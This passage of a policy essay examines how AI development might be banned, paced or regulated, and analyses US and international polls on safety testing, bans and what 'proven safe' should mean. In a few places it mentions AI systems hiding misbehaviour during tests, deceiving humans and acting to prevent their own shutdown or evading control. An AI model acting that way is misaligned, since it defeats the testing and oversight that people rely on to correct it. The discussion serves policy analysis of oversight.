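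Research is harder to monitor because a new algorithm can fit on a memory stick. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That assumption is becoming less reliable. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do much of the research, governments will also have to control how people use existing models, which would be far more intrusive.

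The drafters concede that a government could misuse powers to track chips and researchers, but they reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That danger is serious, but the surveillance could still do harm, so any such law would need narrow powers and independent oversight.

A halt to building data centres would be easier to check, since large construction sites show up in satellite images. In March 2026 Sanders (2026) introduced a separate bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. Congress could meet that condition without anyone showing that AI was safe, and companies could keep training models in existing data centres during the halt.

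Inspectors enforce a ban by examining chips and buildings, so a system that hides misbehaviour cannot get around it by behaving well in tests. This is the ban's main advantage over a licence. Its main weakness is that a single undetected violation could cause the catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent.

### Slowing down instead

Many people inside AI companies want to slow development without banning it. On July 28, 2026, 1,324 employees, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison quotes them as asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown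 became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone.

Amodei argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that today's models still come before the point at which AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. Lifland also doubts that a year or two is enough. He expects the work to take many years, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

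On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Lifland's group estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The gain is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues. The extra time to improve security before training starts may be worth more than those two or three days.

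Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help develop others. Lifland's group estimates that if the company kept this up as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that sets the period at 60 to 90 days. If that applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest a law should control when companies use new models for research rather than when they start training runs.

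Companies can abandon voluntary delays whenever they like. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the industry cannot restrain itself, and that outside monitors have little effect unless governments back them with penalties. In September he pointed out that Amodei's concerns had not led Anthropic to postpone its stock market debut. The company went public in November and raised $81 billion. Amodei wants governments to require other companies to match some of Anthropic's commitments, and notes that companies may need legal help to coordinate.

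Amodei would also let the government block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Officials would then again have to judge whether a model's safety had improved enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland prefers to cap the computation that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could use a company's records to check that it had followed such a cap, or a waiting period, without deciding whether any model was safe. A waiting period would also give examiners two or three months to find a serious fault in a model before the company used it to help build its successor.

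## What the public says should be required

How much risk to accept from AI is partly a political choice, and it belongs to the people who would bear the risk. Polls are the cheapest way to find out what they want, but many ask only how worried people are. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of 2,140 American adults polled by AP-NORC in September 2026 said AI was developing too quickly, while 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one. Legislators can infer that many voters want something done, but not what, because someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might be satisfied with a published test report or might want a permanent ban.

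### Testing, review and the power to block

Some pollsters have asked about particular requirements. Gallup did so in 2025, as Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Verasight, in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), and Quinnipiac University Poll, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), each asked a larger set of questions.

Two other polls come from organisations that campaign for caution. The Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, reported its poll in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The AI Policy Institute, which TIME describes as advocating "a more cautious path", published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

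| Poll | When and whom | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | 2025, US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% for, 9% for speed |
| Future of Life Institute | Sept–Oct 2025, 2,000 US adults | Pause advanced AI immediately until it is proven safe | 64% for |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely US voters | Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% for, 13% against |
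| AI Policy Institute | Same poll | Build no AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control | 82% for, 8% against |
| Verasight | June 2026, 1,690 US adults | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% for, 11% against |
| Verasight | Same poll | Federal power to block a system found to pose a risk | 80% for |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Sept 2026, 1,202 US adults | Meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development | 86% for, 9% against |

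Voters in both parties support most of these measures. In Gallup's poll, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep safety rules even if development slowed.

About four in five Americans also favour caution, whichever drawback the pollster mentions. Gallup's question mentioned slower development. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) found that 77% wanted companies to get AI right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reported that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. This is good evidence that people will accept some drawbacks for the sake of safety, but none of the pollsters said how large those drawbacks would be. Slower development could mean delaying one model by two weeks or every model by ten years.

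Support extends beyond the United States. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a survey of 11 countries in spring 2024. A majority in each wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. Respondents also read varying descriptions of how AI affected jobs. Their demand for strict rules on workplace AI was highest when they read that firms cut jobs without making any extra profit, and it fell sharply when they read that AI also created new jobs.

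High percentages can also hide how many people have no settled view. Verasight's question about independent review offered four degrees of support and opposition but no "not sure" option. The same survey, conducted in the week after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether the model was safe. On this question, 56% chose the option saying they were not familiar enough with the situation, 30% chose the government, and 14% chose Anthropic.

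### Rules, a slowdown or a ban

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between two policies at a time. One of the policies would have banned companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
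| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Voters prefer a ban by more than three to one in the first row and reject it by the same margin in the second, so campaigners on either side could truthfully quote a row that supports them. The institute found a similar change with local data centres, where support for a ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with safety rules rather than one without any.

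The second row probably makes standards look more attractive than they would be in practice. According to the institute, the option required companies to have guardrails that prevent AI from being used to make biological weapons or from evading human control. This assumes that companies can build such guardrails and that somebody can tell whether they work. If either is untrue, voters were comparing a ban with a rule that could not work as described. Some might still prefer standards, because guardrails that probably work are better than none, but the poll cannot show how many.

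When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30% of respondents chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found in September that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The publication Transformer headlined its December poll "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown". A president could claim that anything from Anthropic's six-week delay to a treaty lasting decades satisfied those voters.

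An older poll suggests that support for slowing down is lower when people read the case for both sides. In Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*, from January 2024, respondents read that faster development could make lives better and economies richer, and that some people wanted to slow it for safety. Forty-seven percent preferred to slow down, 24% preferred to speed up, and 29% took neither side. But AI changed a lot between that poll and Quinnipiac's, so wording may explain little of the difference.

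Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster's full report on the Future of Life Institute's poll, shows that respondents rated each approach separately and could support more than one. Since 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an immediate pause, at least 37% must have supported both. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, although heavy regulation was their most popular approach. Respondents who supported conflicting approaches may have meant that they would accept any of them, or they may not have noticed the conflict. Either way, legislators cannot combine these percentages to claim a mandate for a particular bill.

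### What would count as proven safe

The institute's most quoted finding is that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. This includes the 30% who would never allow it and about 34% who would allow it once that is proven.

The reports describe the condition in three ways. The institute's summary first calls it proof that the technology is "safe and controllable", then scientific agreement that it is. Bryson Gillette writes of "confirming it can be controlled and made safe". These conditions would make very different laws. A requirement for proof might never be met, scientists could agree without proof, and a company might claim to have confirmed control after a few successful drills.

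Respondents may well have been thinking of the standard for new drugs, since nearly three-quarters also supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment. Drug regulators approve medicines they know will harm some patients because they expect the benefits to be larger. Someone who wants AI to be "proven safe" in that sense is asking for good evidence and a public decision about the remaining risk, which legislators can write into law.

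A poll's questions can also make proof sound easier or more urgent than it is. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), published by the advocacy group Demand Progress, asked whether companies should be "required to prove their systems are safe" before release. The previous question asked whether people could soon use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction or blackmail users, and 63% said yes. People who have just agreed that AI poses such dangers are likely to want proof of safety. The poll would have been more informative if half the respondents had answered the questions in the opposite order.

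Even neutrally worded poll questions can leave out the hard case. Most people would let the government block a system "found to pose a risk", but officials will more often face a system in which no one has found a risk or can rule one out. Quinnipiac's option of stopping until safety "can be evaluated" is also unclear about this case. Examiners already evaluate models, so some respondents may have wanted a pause of a few months for an evaluation. Others may have wanted the pause to last until an evaluation could give a reliable answer, which might never happen.

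A better question would describe the choice officials face. Suppose tests have lowered the estimated chance that a model is misaligned from 10% to 5%, and no available test can lower it further. Should the law let a company use the model to handle insurance claims? Should it let the company use it to control a power grid? Pollsters could ask half of a sample this version and the other half the usual "proven safe" question. The difference in answers would show how far support for requiring proof depends on believing that proof is available.

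Better-informed people seem more cautious. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 72% of those who scored high on knowledge of AI opposed superhuman AI outright or until it was shown to be safe, compared with 49% of those who scored low. But part of the gap comes from the knowledge test itself, which gave points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, so people already worried about AI were likely to score higher.

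Proof of alignment would also leave many of the public's concerns unaddressed. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. In the institute's poll, 65% thought that the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it. An AI system that does exactly what its owner intends could concentrate power further.

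### How likely is a disaster, and how much risk is too much?

Disagreements about AI policy often mix a question of fact with questions of value. The factual question is how likely an AI system is to cause a disaster. The value questions are how large a chance of disaster people should accept in return for the benefits, and who should decide.

Experts have more to contribute to the first question, but they disagree widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but some researchers gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event on the subject at Harvard University gave an average answer of 50.5% to a similar question beforehand.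 People who are already worried are more likely to go to such an event, so that figure is a poor guide to what the public thinks. The researchers' figures are also opinions, since there are no past cases of superintelligence to check them against.

The disagreement over whether the chance of extinction is closer to 5% or 16% matters only to people whose limit lies between those figures, say at 10%. Someone who would accept at most a one-in-a-million chance should oppose going ahead at either figure, and someone who would accept a 20% chance should be willing to go ahead at either. Many arguments about the probability would therefore be unnecessary if people first said how much risk they would accept. However, the survey asked about all future AI, so its figures cannot be used as the risk from releasing one model.

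AI researchers know more than most people about how models fail, but that gives them no special right to decide how much risk everyone else should accept. They may also want different laws from the public. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed both groups about AI that has experiences of its own. Two-thirds of researchers disagreed with government bans on such systems, compared with 41% of the public. Two-thirds of the public wanted immediate regulation, while researchers were almost evenly divided. More of the public (59%) than researchers (46%) thought these systems would be more dangerous than other AI. The groups may therefore disagree about the facts, about how much danger is acceptable, or both. To find out, a survey would have to ask separately how likely people think harm is and how much risk they would accept.

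None of the polls in the tables asked people what limit they would set on the risk. People find very small probabilities hard to judge, and many would give much the same answer for one in a million as for one in a hundred million. A pollster could make the question easier by explaining what risk regulators allow from a nuclear power station and asking whether the limit for AI should be stricter, looser or the same.

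The public is also divided about who should make the decision. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74% of American voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Yet The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), which describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, reported that 67% do not trust the government to do so and 59% do not trust companies. Gallup's results suggest that voters may want elected governments to set the rules and somebody else to do the testing. Seventy-two percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, but only 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% the companies.

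A citizens' assembly could study the value question better than a poll. Ireland convened one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. Organisers select members of the public at random, give them several days to hear and question experts with opposing views, and ask them for recommendations. An assembly on AI could hear from researchers who think no evidence can confirm a model is safe and from others who think a safety case can be good enough. Its members could then say what chance of a disaster they would accept, for which uses, and in return for what. The organisers would have considerable influence through their choice of speakers, so supporters and opponents of a ban should both have a say in that choice. Legislators would still decide, but they would know what members thought after hearing the main difficulty, which a short poll leaves out.

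### Questions anyone can put to a company or a candidate

Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reported that 81% of American voters think it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for regulating AI and protecting jobs. People can judge such a plan without first settling how likely a disaster is. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both ask a company:

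- Which dangerous abilities or aims did you test for and fail to rule out?
- Who outside the company examined the model, what were they allowed to see, and could you have stopped them publishing?
- In your last unannounced drill, how long did your staff take to stop the model?
- If the model injures people who never agreed to use it, can you pay for the damage?

A company that has done the work can answer all of these questions with records, and a refusal to answer is also informative. The AI Policy Institute found that 86% of voters want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. The third question tests whether a company has an off switch that works in practice.

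Candidates for office should have to state and defend their positions on the choices that companies have no right to make. A voter could ask candidates which uses they would forbid even if a model had passed every test, and how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept on the public's behalf. A candidate who wants AI "proven safe" should say what evidence would be enough. If no evidence would be enough, the candidate is proposing a permanent ban and should defend it as one.
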